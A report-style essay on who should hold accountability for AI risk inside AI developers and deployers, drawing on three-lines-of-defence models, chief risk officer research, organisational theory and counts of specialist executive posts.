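# Where accountability for AI risk should sit inside AI developers and deployers

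## What it means to be accountable for AI risk inside a company

In July 2026, OpenAI chose to put its safety teams under an executive who also runs research rather than under a separate head of safety. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Mia Glaese would lead both research and safety, with the title VP of Research and Safety.

Companies that train AI models (developers) and companies that use them in their own work (deployers) have appointed chief risk officers, heads of safety and responsible-AI leads, and several have since merged or dropped the posts. People disagree about whether such a specialist makes a company's decisions safer or lets everyone else stop worrying about risk. Job titles help little in settling this, because a "head of safety" might run tests, have the power to block a release, or write reports that the chief executive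 can ignore.

Accountability is the duty of a named person or body to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls advanced AI, uses "answerability" for the weaker condition in which somebody must explain a decision but the explanation need not lead to any consequences. A company that records who approved each release, but never corrects or sanctions anyone whatever the record shows, has only answerability.

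### Doing the work, owning the risk, overseeing, assuring

Suppose a developer has finished a new model. Its testers have found that the model gives real help to people who write malicious software. The filters block most requests for this help, but not all. The product team has announced a launch date. Somebody must now decide whether to release the model, offer it only to vetted customers, or hold it back while engineers improve the filters.

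The engineers who ran the tests and built the filters are doing safety work. They produce the evidence and reduce the risk, but they may have no say over the launch. The risk owner decides whether the filters are good enough, and if a criminal gets past them, she has to explain why she thought they were. Risk oversight is the job of someone who checks and challenges her decision without taking it over. The overseer might ask why the testers had only four days or whether anyone tried the attacks that the filters miss, and goes to the board if the answers are poor. Assurance is the job of an auditor, who checks that the company's controls exist and work but doesn't judge whether this particular launch is wise. The auditor checks whether the testers followed the company's rules, whether the overseer saw their results, and whether the filters in the launch memo are running.

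A developer can employ hundreds of safety researchers and still have nobody accountable for the misuse risk of a given launch, so the size of a safety team is not a reliable measure of oversight.

European regulators use a similar division. In July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter assigns ownership of a risk to the executives whose business produces it, such as the head of research or the head of product, and oversight to a board committee or another independent body. A separate executive, perhaps a chief risk officer, handles "support and monitoring", which is also a form of oversight because it leaves the decision with the owner. That executive's duties include conducting risk assessments, so the overseer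 does some of the safety work. There is a good case for this, because if the malware testers report to the head of research, the owner of the risk controls the evidence that everyone else uses to judge her.

### Three lines of defence

Many companies organise these duties using the three lines of defence model, which became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08. The Institute of Internal Auditors publishes the best-known version. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI developer could apply the model.

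The first line is the people who build the product and bring it to customers. Responsibility starts with a project's research lead at a lab, or a product's manager at a large technology company. It then passes up through middle managers to the executive who runs research or product development, such as the chief scientific officer or the chief technology officer. These people own the risk and keep the board informed of its level. In the malware case, the research lead arranges the tests and the executive decides whether to launch. Schuett advises against splitting the top position between two executives, because that can dilute responsibility.

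The second line helps these managers and challenges them. It contains the risk management team and, usually, the legal and compliance staff (who count as first line if they make the compliance decisions themselves instead of advising on them). For example, the risk team might help design the malware tests and then dispute the research lead's conclusion. A chief risk officer answers for the risk management process and reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Schuett observes that a lab's technical safety researchers rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and on balance he would not assign them to the second line. He is also wary of setting up a new AI risk team at a big company that already has a risk department, because it could be unclear which team is responsible.

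Internal audit is the third line. Its head, the chief audit executive, reports to the board, typically through the audit committee, which keeps the auditors independent of the managers whose work they check. Non-executive directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they supervise, so they need a source those executives do not control. In the malware case, the auditors would review every step that led to the launch, including whether the risk team did its job. The board oversees all three lines. It delegates to management, receives the reports, and answers to the company's stakeholders.

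In a 2015 survey covering 166 countries, 75% of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett could find no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns only internal audit. In a small survey of 37 heads of audit at multinationals in Germany, managers whose units had been audited perceived a greater fall in risk than managers whose units had not.

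Critics argue that people in the first line often gain more from profit than from caution. Those in the second line may be too close to the first, or know too little, to object, and may see only what the first line chooses to show them. The layers can also create a false sense of security. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya, two scholars of the model, who complain that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The second line's lack of expertise is probably worse at an AI developer than at a bank, because the people who best understand a new AI model are mostly those who built it.

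When Schuett wrote, he saw no public sign that the labs or the large technology companies had adopted the model, though the large companies did have internal auditors. Three years later, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) described developers that commission outside tests of their AI models' capabilities and collect security certificates. It found little evidence that anyone was checking governance or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks, the published policies on how a developer assesses severe risks and who decides what to do about them. An outside firm may well have tested a new AI model's ability to produce malware, but checks on whether the person entitled to stop the launch saw the result appear to be rare.

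### A risk officer who does not own the risk

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue against giving one senior specialist responsibility for all AI risk. They want a chief risk officer who runs the risk process but owns none of the risks. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses developers' risk management.

They argue that a named senior manager should own each risk, because senior managers create or reduce risk when they decide what to train and what to ship. Those managers should make their decisions under go/no-go rules that the company has fixed beforehand. They also have deadlines and performance targets, which tend to take priority over safety, so a chief risk officer has to challenge them. If she also made the risk decisions, she would be reviewing her own choices, which is the conflict of interest her post was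 meant to remove. The manager therefore keeps the decision, and the chief risk officer answers for the process by making sure that the tests were run, the list of risks and their owners is current, and the board has the information it needs.

In the malware case, this divides blame fairly cleanly. If nobody tested the filters, or the results never reached the people deciding whether to launch, the chief risk officer has failed. The head of product is accountable if they had the results and launched anyway.

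The same distinction appeared earlier in finance. The FSB, an international body that monitors the financial system, defines a firm's independent risk management function as identifying, measuring and monitoring risks, recommending ways to control them, and reporting. The definition does not include making the business decision. The EU chapter is more explicit about conflicts of interest. Unless it is a small company, a developer that wants the Commission to presume it has allocated responsibilities properly must keep the monitoring executive out of research and product development. A merged research-and-safety post like OpenAI's fits that rule only if another executive does the monitoring.

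The weak point is the risk officer's authority. A determined head of product can ignore her advice, and Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count warning, auditing or recommending as control. The company could give the officer a veto, but that would still fall short of ownership, because she could hold a launch that someone else had set in motion but could not order one. The head of product may also start to treat the absence of a veto as a safety clearance and stop making the judgement herself. Campos and colleagues leave the decision with the managers and have the board and the auditors support challenges to it, which helps only if the board listens.

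### Where accountability can sit

Somebody has to have the last word on a launch, and there are five usual candidates. (Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an example of the dedicated post.)

| Who has the last word | Main argument for | Main argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Commands every team and can commit the whole company. | Also answers for revenue and for keeping up with rivals, and has little time to study any one launch. |
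| Head of research or product | Knows the model and controls the work that creates the risk. | Has targets and deadlines that reward release. |
| Dedicated risk executive | Has the time and training to weigh the risk, and no product to ship. | Colleagues may stop treating the risk as theirs, or go around an officer who lacks authority. |
| Internal committee | Brings legal, security and research knowledge together, so that one enthusiast cannot push a launch through. | Each member can expect another to object, and afterwards no single person answers. |
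| Board | Can dismiss the chief executive and has reason to look past the next launch. | Meets too seldom for fast decisions and depends on executives for its information. |

A chief executive can make commitments that a head of safety could hardly make. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access of the kind employees have, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to doing the same.

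Committees are harder to judge. An OpenAI spokesperson told the publication Obsolete that the company had at one stage put all its safety governance under one committee, the Safety Advisory Group. Rosenbacke and colleagues would not accept a committee as the owner of a decision. They want a named person whom others can later ask to explain the decision, with the committee's evidence and objections recorded alongside the name. The FCA, which regulates financial firms in Britain, similarly separates advice from responsibility. It considers the governing body "ultimately responsible" for risk governance and suggests a risk committee to support and advise it. But making a board ultimately responsible does not settle who can postpone a particular launch.

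Deployers have the same five places to choose from but less control over the system they answer for. Suppose a bank builds the new model into a tool for its programmers. The bank did not train the model and probably cannot inspect the filters. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) describes this as a gap between formal accountability, which stays with the organisation that uses the system, and authority over the system's behaviour, much of which lies with vendors. Deployers still decide whether to use a system and how much authority to give it, and *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) rests much of its case on this point. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) offers a workable rule for dividing the job, which is that each organisation takes on the risk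 tasks for which it has enough information and ability to act, or substantially more than others in the chain. Under that rule, the developer tests for malware, and a manager at the bank is accountable for deciding which staff may use the tool and whether it may run code without approval.

### What a better safety decision would look like

The obvious yardstick is harm, and it is a poor one. Severe misuse is rare and partly a matter of luck, so a reckless launch may hurt nobody while a careful one goes wrong. Judging by results can also reward the wrong habits: Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sick. Counting the launches that a company stopped is no better, and they warn that such a count "is not a score". They would judge the decision by what happened before it: whether the evidence was disclosed and the uncertainty stated, whether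 a warning got a written answer, and whether the person who gave the warning was left alone. The figure they find most telling is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before any stop was needed. (A head of product could inflate that too, by proposing something indefensible and graciously giving way.)

In the malware case, a decision is better if the risk owner learns the filters' failure rate while she can still move the date, someone with standing disputes her interpretation of it, and she picks an option that is reasonable given what the company knows at the time. That option need not be the more cautious one. A risk officer also improves a decision by showing that a restriction is pointless and getting it lifted.

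Hardly any of this is visible from outside. The public sees what a company launches but not the versions someone persuaded it to drop, and nobody can observe what the same company would have done without its risk officer. Published safety frameworks provide only part of the missing information. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. They found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. They also warn that their scores understate developers whose practices are better than their documents, and don't show whether a developer follows its framework. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual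 summary of test results.

An independent auditor could tell these cases apart, but *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of empirical research, points out that a company controls the terms on which the evaluators it hires work. Anyone who wants to measure a risk officer's effect therefore has to start with firms that disclose more than AI developers do, which in practice are mostly banks.

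## Theory: how a specialist executive can add to care or displace it

### Why companies create the posts

A company may appoint a specialist chief because it lacks a skill, or because it wants outsiders to see that it has one, and the reason affects what the officer can do. The management scholars José Luis Alvarez and Silviya Svejenova studied the spread of these posts using about 560 reports by consulting and executive search firms. Their examples in INSEAD Knowledge's *The X Factor in Crafting New CXO Roles Successfully* show four motives. A chief executive cannot follow every subject, so she gives one to somebody who can concentrate on it. Some subjects, such as cybersecurity, need expertise that the existing executives lack. Others fall between departments. Levi Strauss, for example, appointed a chief strategy and artificial intelligence officer to bridge two areas that used to work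 separately. Companies also make these appointments to show employees, investors and regulators that they take a subject seriously.

All four apply to the launch with the leaky malware filters. Somebody has to notice the test result, understand it, and bring the testers, lawyers and product team together to discuss it. A regulator won't be in that discussion but can at least see that the company employs a chief risk officer.

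A post created as a signal can still have substance. Alvarez and Svejenova think that a new post can make a company's commitment more visible and accountable, and an officer hired for show may turn out to be stubborn. In an earlier chapter, *Changing the C-suite* (Svejenova and Alvarez, 2017), they argue that companies create such posts deliberately, not automatically, in response to outside demands that can conflict. AI developers face investors who want launches and regulators who want caution, and appointing a head of safety lets a company promise both. The conflict remains as part of the officer's job, and outsiders cannot tell from her title whether she has the power to do anything about it.

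### Structure without practice

The suspicion that organisations create offices mainly for appearance is much older than AI. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its offices, programmes and written policies) from its daily work. They argued that much formal structure exists because outsiders regard it as proper, rather than because it coordinates work, as the usual theory held. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, which brings money and better odds of survival, whether or not the structures achieve anything. For example, organisations adopt safety programmes and hire safety professionals once laws, unions and public opinion recognise them. Symbolic adoption means creating a post mainly for its effect on outsiders, with little change in practice.

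A structure adopted for appearances tends to get in the way of the work. An organisation that drops it loses legitimacy, but enforcing it makes the work less efficient. Meyer and Rowan think that organisations commonly avoid this choice by decoupling, which means keeping the structure but letting it have little effect on the work. Managers hand the matter to professionals and stop inspecting it. They keep the goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, in their example, aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly. A decoupled AI developer would have a head of safety, a policy and a review meeting, but none of them would affect the launch date, and nobody would count how often the review had changed a launch.

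Meyer and Rowan expect more decoupling where outsiders find the output hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car more easily than the output of a school or a research unit. AI safety work also seems hard to judge, because a year without a disaster proves little about its quality. The theory therefore predicts a good deal of decoupling at AI developers, though the 1977 article supports it with argument and illustrations and does not test it. Meyer and Rowan also deny that the good faith in decoupled organisations is fraudulent, because the people who keep up formal appearances often work hard to get good results informally. A research lead might fix the filters after an informal word with a tester, while the formal review contributes nothing. An outsider who saw only the review would underrate the company.

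*Working law*, by Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and organisations, starts from the fact that virtually all American companies have antidiscrimination policies, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs. Edelman attributes this partly to the law being broad and ambiguous. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what the word meant and measure their own compliance, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* recounts from an article she published in 1992. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that employers' grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies became symbols of compliance, and that such structures in turn influenced what judges took compliance to be.

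The same could happen with AI. If a law requires adequate risk management and nobody can say what that is, having a chief risk officer and a committee becomes the obvious evidence of it. The EU's Code of Practice already moves partway in this direction, with its presumption in favour of developers that follow a set pattern. This has an advantage, because a regulator can check an organisation chart, whereas few regulators could second-guess every launch. But a company that wants only the presumption can get it with the chart alone, without managing risk well.

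### Managers who relax

A genuine post can still do harm if everyone else takes less care. They might do so through diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less duty to act when several people could. The idea comes from research on bystanders, which found that people are less likely to help somebody in trouble when others are present. *Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context* extends it to e-mail, where a request sent to several people may get no answer from any of them. A warning about the malware filters, copied to the head of product, the head of safety and two lawyers, could go unanswered in the same way. Responsibility can also diffuse between deployer and developer, as when a bank assumes that the developer has dealt with misuse, while the developer assumes that the bank will restrict who can use the tool.

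Bystanders help more often than their reputation suggests when the danger is obvious. According to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) found that the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies and can reverse. Camera footage of public aggression in three countries showed bystanders stepping in during nine incidents out of ten. AI risks are seldom so obvious. When a filter fails on some unusual requests, the danger is ambiguous and the problem is easy to put off, so the e-mail is probably the better comparison.

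Licensing is a different idea. In psychology, it means that somebody who has done a good deed feels free to behave a little worse afterwards. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell et al., 2017) applies this to companies as "organizational licensing". When a bank appoints a chief risk officer, the managers of its trading desks police their own risk-taking less. The paper offers this as one explanation for the growth of risky derivatives at banks that had such officers. In an article from the University of Toronto, lead author Kim Pernell suggests more simply that the new post signalled to other managers that somebody else was already handling risk.

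Pernell's version describes a division of labour and doesn't require anyone to feel virtuous. A head of product may quite reasonably believe that the specialist has the problem covered, and the remedy would be to show her that she still owns the risk. If she felt instead that the company could be less careful because it had hired a head of safety, reminding her of her duties might help much less.

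The evidence for the moral version is thin. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they found moderate licensing (about half a standard deviation) when other people were watching and none when nobody was. They conclude that people take licence when they have a good reputation to draw on, and they find the evidence on self-image inconclusive. They left out experiments in which people took licence from somebody else's good deed, which is the case that matters most here because the head of product did not appoint the risk officer. *Licensing via Credentials* mentions some support for this vicarious licensing, but warns that estimates across the whole field shrink to little or nothing after correction. If managers do relax when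 a specialist arrives, Pernell's division of labour seems the more likely cause.

### The wrong agenda, or too little power

Specialists also bring the habits of their profession. Compliance staff have tended to exaggerate the threat of government punishment, which expands their own role in the company. *Be Careful What You Regulate* (Dobbin, 2015) argues that chief risk officers at banks, by contrast, were trained to maximise risk-adjusted returns and pushed their banks towards the limit of what was safe while advertising their ability to comply with the law. Pernell traces this to the 1990s, when a booming economy left risk managers with less power and they began to promote themselves as able to raise profits.

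Heads of safety at AI developers might overstate risks or accept too many. One who wants a bigger team has reason to make every test result sound alarming. Another, with a background in research, might favour training a more dangerous model because her team would learn a lot from studying it. Both could be acting in good faith and be excellent at their jobs as they understand them. A company that hires a specialist for her judgement gets the judgement of her profession, which may differ from what the company wanted.

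Other officers can do too little. Alvarez and Svejenova describe a concern that new diversity chiefs may lack a clear mandate, a recognised territory and agreed decision rights. A head of safety in that position can warn about the filters but cannot delay the launch, yet journalists will look up her name when a criminal gets past the filters. This arrangement suits the head of product, and it gives her a reason to avoid awkward findings, since each one proves that she knew. Ethics staff who speak up can also bear the risk personally.

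### The problem of many hands

Blame falls on the wrong person partly because the right one is hard to identify. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands and wrote that so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. In the malware case, five people contributed without doing anything dramatic. A tester ran out of time, an engineer thought the filters were provisional, a lawyer approved the terms of use, a product manager set the date, and an executive signed off.

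Thompson doesn't let them off. In *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), he holds a person responsible if her act or omission helped to cause the outcome and she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. He then goes through the usual excuses:

- "Someone else would have approved it anyway" fails because everybody in the chain could say it, and then nobody would be responsible.
- Ignorance excuses a person only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who rewards speed should expect people to cut corners, even if she could not have predicted which ones.
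- "I had no choice" usually means that the person disliked the options, and she still answers for picking among them.

He also recommends describing the failure narrowly. Perhaps nobody caused "AI misuse", but somebody decided that four days of testing were enough.

Thompson admits that this has limits. After a great disaster, the individual shares of blame do not add up to anything like the harm. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that philosophers are too quick to declare such shortfalls. In later work, they divide Thompson's problem into "responsibility voids", where nobody is responsible for the outcome, and "fragmented" responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility for the malware launch looks fragmented, since the tester answers for the gaps in the tests, the product manager for the date, and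 the executive for accepting both. Somebody has to put those fragments together before the launch, which is a decent argument for having a risk officer.

Thompson's own remedy, which he calls ironic, is to add more hands, with more precisely defined duties. He wants overseers to be independent and to know the organisation well, but concedes that these requirements conflict, because much inside knowledge comes from friendships with the people an overseer is watching. He would also separate conflicting tasks. Before the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010, a single US agency both promoted offshore drilling and regulated its safety. The government later split it into three.

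An extra officer can also make the problem of many hands worse. Thompson (2014) notes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that when a political leader ceremonially "takes responsibility", she typically suffers few consequences, and the search for those at fault often stops. A head of safety who resigns after a bad launch could also bring that search to an end, though she would suffer consequences herself.

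### A worked example

Thompson's extra hands help only if the existing ones keep working. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, similarly argued that more guards at nuclear plants may produce less security. Guards may shirk because others are on duty, one fault may defeat several safeguards at once, and people who feel protected may take more risks. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that adding guards brings no substantial benefit. A rough calculation indicates how much less careful people would have to become before an extra checker did harm.

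In this invented example, line managers at a developer catch 60 of every 100 serious problems in new models and miss 40. The company appoints a specialist who independently catches 30% of whatever the managers miss. She finds 12 of the 40, so 28 slip through. Then the managers relax and catch only 40, leaving 60. She finds 18 of those, and 42 slip through, two more than before she was appointed.

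The managers' catch rate can fall from 60% to about 43% before the post does net harm. The executive catches 30% of what they miss, so if *m* is the managers' new catch rate, the overall miss rate returns to the original 40% when 0.7 × (1 − *m*) = 0.4, which gives *m* of about 43%.

That margin depends heavily on how good she is. If she caught half of what the managers missed, their own catch rate could fall to 20% before the margin ran out. If she caught a tenth, it could fall only to about 56%, and a symbolic officer who caught nothing would leave no margin. So a weak post may be more dangerous than it looks, because its title could make the managers relax as much as a strong post's would.

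The assumption of independence also matters. Suppose the specialist catches only the easiest 30% of problems, and the managers catch those too. This could easily happen if they all read the same test results. She then adds nothing while the managers are alert. If they become less careful, she catches none of the additional problems they miss, unless they start to miss the easy ones.

| Specialist | Managers catch | Problems that slip through |
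|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| Independent | 60% | 28% |
| Independent | 43% | 40% |
| Independent | 40% | 42% |
| Catches only what managers also catch | 60% | 40% |
| Catches only what managers also catch | 40% | 60% |

A specialist who uses different methods or has her own testers is therefore more useful than one who reviews the product team's slides. The example leaves out false alarms and the drawbacks of delay, and it treats all serious problems as equally serious.

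Experiments on double-checking suggest that people relax less than pessimists fear when someone else checks the same work. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments in which volunteers searched simulated mammograms for rare targets. In each, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. Neither checker slackened in the first experiment, where the second could not see the first one's marks. In the other experiment, second checkers could see the marks and spent less time than first checkers, though not significantly less than people working alone. In the last block of that experiment, the pairs found about six of the nine targets, compared with about three for people working alone, but also raised more false alarms.

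Earlier studies that Cymek reviews are less encouraging. In one, people monitored an automated chemical plant, and those with partners cut back so much on checking that two together checked about as much as one person alone. The second person added little, but the pair did not do worse than one person, which would be the harmful case.

One of Cymek's findings counts against the fear that managers will be the ones to relax. In her experiments, the second checkers eased off when they saw the first checkers' work. The first checkers, who knew that somebody would see their marks, if anything searched slightly longer than people working alone. A risk officer normally reviews a launch after the manager has, so a head of product who expects awkward questions may prepare more carefully, while the risk officer may approve a memo from a colleague with a good record with little scrutiny. However, Cymek's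 volunteers had nothing else to do and no bonus that depended on a launch date. Second checkers eased off a good deal more in an earlier experiment in which people juggled several tasks, which is closer to a manager's day.

### When the post disappears

Absorption occurs when a separate post ends and its duties pass to other managers or teams. It is sometimes a retreat, but the company may have intended the post to end. Alvarez and Svejenova advise deciding at the outset how permanent a role should be, and they cite a report on chief digital officers by the consultancy PwC, titled "Adapt, disrupt, transform, disappear". A developer without a head of safety may have reached the stage where every research lead routinely tests for malware, or it may have stopped testing properly.

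In the invented company, the result depends heavily on the managers. In the good case, they catch 60% of problems and the specialist brings misses down to 28%. If she leaves, they must catch 72% to keep misses at that level. In the bad case, her presence has let them slide to catching 40%. If they recover to 60% after she leaves, misses fall slightly, from 42% to 40%. If they have lost the habit and stay at 40%, misses rise to 60%. The organisation chart is the same in each case. Thompson would be wary of this reasoning, since he thinks adding oversight to existing officers' job descriptions is not enough.

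Five checks help to distinguish a duty that has become routine from one that has lapsed. They were drawn up for this report and are not an established test, but the disasters that Thompson studied give a reason for each.

1. The duty has a named owner. When the *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded, the workers on it did not know who was in charge.
2. Somebody responsible for the risk has the authority to stop work, including a training run or a launch. Supervisors on the drilling project ignored early warnings that key equipment might fail, and a person who can only warn has no answer to that.
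3. The duty comes with staff and a budget. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States created a director of national intelligence to coordinate its agencies, but the director never received the control over money and personnel that the job required.
4. The person who does the job has a direct line to the board. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, had more regular access to the president under Clinton than under Bush, and believed that the Bush administration had downgraded his office.
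5. A written record shows who saw the evidence, who objected and who decided. The commission on the September 11 attacks wrote that "information was not shared", which left readers unable to tell whose job needed redesigning.

A missing item is not always a sign of neglect. A developer with twenty employees may not need a separate safety budget, but one with thousands and no named owner has probably let the duty lapse. The checks apply equally well to posts that still exist. A company could satisfy most of them for show by naming an owner and funding a team, then ignoring both. The record is the hardest to fake, if someone outside the launch team can read it and compare it with what the company released. News reports named the holder of OpenAI's merged research-and-safety post, which satisfies the first check, but reports of a reorganisation rarely contain the evidence needed for the other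 four.

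## Counts of executive posts: how specialist roles spread, shrink and merge

Most AI risk posts are only a few years old, so nobody knows yet how long they will last. But companies have been adding other specialists to their top teams for decades, and researchers have counted some of those posts year by year.

*The Rise of the Functional Manager* (Guadalupe, Wulf and Li) tracked 300 Fortune 500 companies (the largest in the United States by revenue) from 1986 to 2006. The average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive doubled from five to ten. Four of the five added positions were for functional executives, who run a single specialism such as finance or marketing across the firm, and one was for a line manager. The growth seems to have continued after 2006. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reports that the average senior executive team grew by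 160% between 1990 and 2023, although nearly all "chief" titles declined in 2023.

Some of the new executives took decisions away from line managers. Before Lou Gerstner took over IBM in 1993, its divisions did their own marketing, running 100 campaigns through various agencies. Gerstner hired a chief marketing officer, who moved the work to a single agency.

Pay data suggest that other companies did much the same. Guadalupe and colleagues found that each extra executive for a product function, such as marketing or research, was associated with 5.4% lower total pay for the heads of divisions. They found no such link for administrative functions such as finance and law, whose executives mostly monitor whether the divisions follow company policy. These are correlations, and a company that centralises its marketing may have other reasons to pay its division heads less. But they fit the distinction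 between owning a risk and overseeing it. Judging by pay, a line manager's job shrinks when an executive takes over decisions, but not when the executive only monitors them. A chief risk officer who owns no risks would be a monitor in this sense. Pay data can't show whether the managers she monitors become less careful.

### Lasting institution or passing fashion

The chief financial officer is the obvious example of a specialist executive post that has lasted. In *The CIO Position at the Crossroads*, Denford and Dacin (2009) cite a 2004 study by the sociologist Dirk Zorn for the view that the post is now taken for granted in corporate culture. They ask whether the position of chief information officer, a title coined in 1981, will become equally secure.

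They predicted that if the post became an institution, it would spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. If it was a fashion, it would stay rare for a long time, then rise and fall equally fast, because companies that had copied their peers without checking the benefits would have little reason to keep the post once the mood changed. Earlier downturns gave some support to the more pessimistic prediction. After 1990 and 2001, companies tended to move their chief information officers from under the chief executive to under the chief financial officer, who wanted them to control costs.

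For a pilot study, Denford and Dacin read the annual reports that 25 large American companies filed with the securities regulator between 1994 and 2008. Ten of the companies listed a chief information officer among their corporate officers at some point, but only the railway Norfolk Southern did so throughout. At most seven companies listed one in any year, far too few to fit either curve.

A later count suggests that the post of chief information officer lasted. In *Chief Digital Officers*, Firk, Hanelt and colleagues (2021) collected annual data on 913 large American and European companies from 2010 to 2018. Companies had a chief information officer in 59% of these annual observations. They searched a database of senior managers rather than lists of corporate officers, so the figure does not show growth since the pilot. Still, if the post had been only a fashion, it should have collapsed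 within thirty years.

### The rise and peak of the chief digital officer

Firk and colleagues focused on a newer post, the chief digital officer. This executive leads a company's move to digital products and ways of working, partly by pushing colleagues to go faster and partly by coordinating their work. Fewer than 1% of the companies had one in 2010. The share reached 6% in 2014, 18% in 2016 and 22% in 2017, then rose by only one percentage point in 2018.

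In retail, which had adopted the post early, the share fell from 35% in 2016 to 26% in 2018. The sample contained only 67 retailers, so the fall amounts to just five or six companies.

The reasons for having the post also changed. In the early years, companies that faced many digital start-ups were more likely to have a digital chief. This effect faded after 2014, while the need to coordinate a diversified business became more important. Companies were also more likely to have a digital chief when others in their industry had just appointed one. This may reflect imitation, but competitors also tend to face the same problems at the same time.

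IMD's *The five stages of the Chief Digital Officer*, an article from a Swiss business school, puts the share of large public companies with a chief digital officer at 21%. The figure comes from *The 2019 Chief Digital Officer Study Global Findings* (2019) by the consultancy PwC Strategy&. An academic study by Sven Kunisch, Markus Menz and Robert Langan found a much lower share. It counted 116 chief digital officers in 2018, at about 5% of the companies studied, according to Aarhus BSS's *Meet your ‘new’ digital boss*, an account from Kunisch's university.

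| Count for 2018 | Companies | What counted as a chief digital officer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunisch, Menz and Langan, as reported by Aarhus BSS | S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies | The title, in a database of executives | About 5% |
| Firk and colleagues, US companies only | S&P 500, an index of large US companies | Company-wide responsibility for digital strategy, under any title | 17% |
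| Firk and colleagues, full sample | S&P 500 and large companies in Western Europe | The same | 23% |
| PwC Strategy& (consultancy) | The 2,500 most valuable listed companies worldwide | Responsibility for digital strategy, under any title | 21% |

These figures are compatible, because large companies and European ones are more likely to have the post, and a search for the function finds people whom a search for the title misses. Half of the German companies in Firk's data had a digital chief in 2018. PwC's 21% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many very large companies had given somebody the job. It overstates how many had a new member of the top team, because only 54% of the people PwC counted held a C-level ("chief") post, while the rest held posts such as vice president or director. About 11% of the companies had a digital chief at C-level.

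In strategy+business' *Have we reached “peak” chief digital officer?*, two PwC consultants argued that the post had peaked, citing a fall in the number of new posts at the companies in PwC's sample from 160 in 2016 to 124 in 2017 and 54 in 2018. Yet Kunisch and his colleagues found that most of the surge in the American companies they studied came in 2018, when the number of digital chiefs rose by 22, or about a quarter. Both could be right if smaller companies were still catching up while the largest had nearly finished appointing digital chiefs. Kunisch said only that the trend might have peaked in 2018 and that other executives might have taken over the role since.

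PwC's figures are weak evidence that posts were already disappearing. It found 475 digital chiefs in 2016 and 536 in 2018, a gain of 61, although companies had supposedly created 178 posts in 2017 and 2018. If all of those were new, roughly 117 posts must have closed or belonged to companies that had dropped out of the top 2,500. But PwC's slides label the same figures as people hired, and some of those people may have filled existing posts.

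### How long the holders stay

IMD also puts the average tenure of a chief digital officer at 31 months, which it calls the shortest of any top executive. It cites its own research but gives no sample or method. O'Reilly's *Making the CDO Role a Success* gives a similar figure of about two and a half years, compared with five or more for chief executives.

IMD's average of 31 months in the job is plausible. It implies that nearly 40% of people leave each year once the number of posts is stable, and PwC consultants reported that a third of digital posts changed hands in 2018. (Elsewhere in their article, the third is the share of all original post-holders who have since been replaced, which would mean much slower turnover.) IMD also reports that more than 70% of digital chiefs came from outside the company, whereas PwC's breakdown by industry implies about half, probably because the two looked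 at different groups of people.

Average tenure also tends to be short in new posts. Hardly any company had a chief digital officer before 2011, so very few people could have held the job for ten years when IMD did its research. The same will be true of heads of AI safety for some time.

Claims about which executive post has the shortest tenure are weaker still. WARC's *Structuring for effectiveness*, an article for marketers, says it is the chief marketing officer, with a median of 27.5 months according to the search firm Spencer Stuart. DataIQ's *1.9 Years*, which draws on a report made with the software vendor Databricks, puts the average for chief data officers in Europe at 1.9 years. These figures can't be used to rank the posts, because a median is usually lower than an average when a few people stay for a very long time. The rankings also deserve caution because search firms earn money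 when executives move, and vendors sell to the executives concerned.

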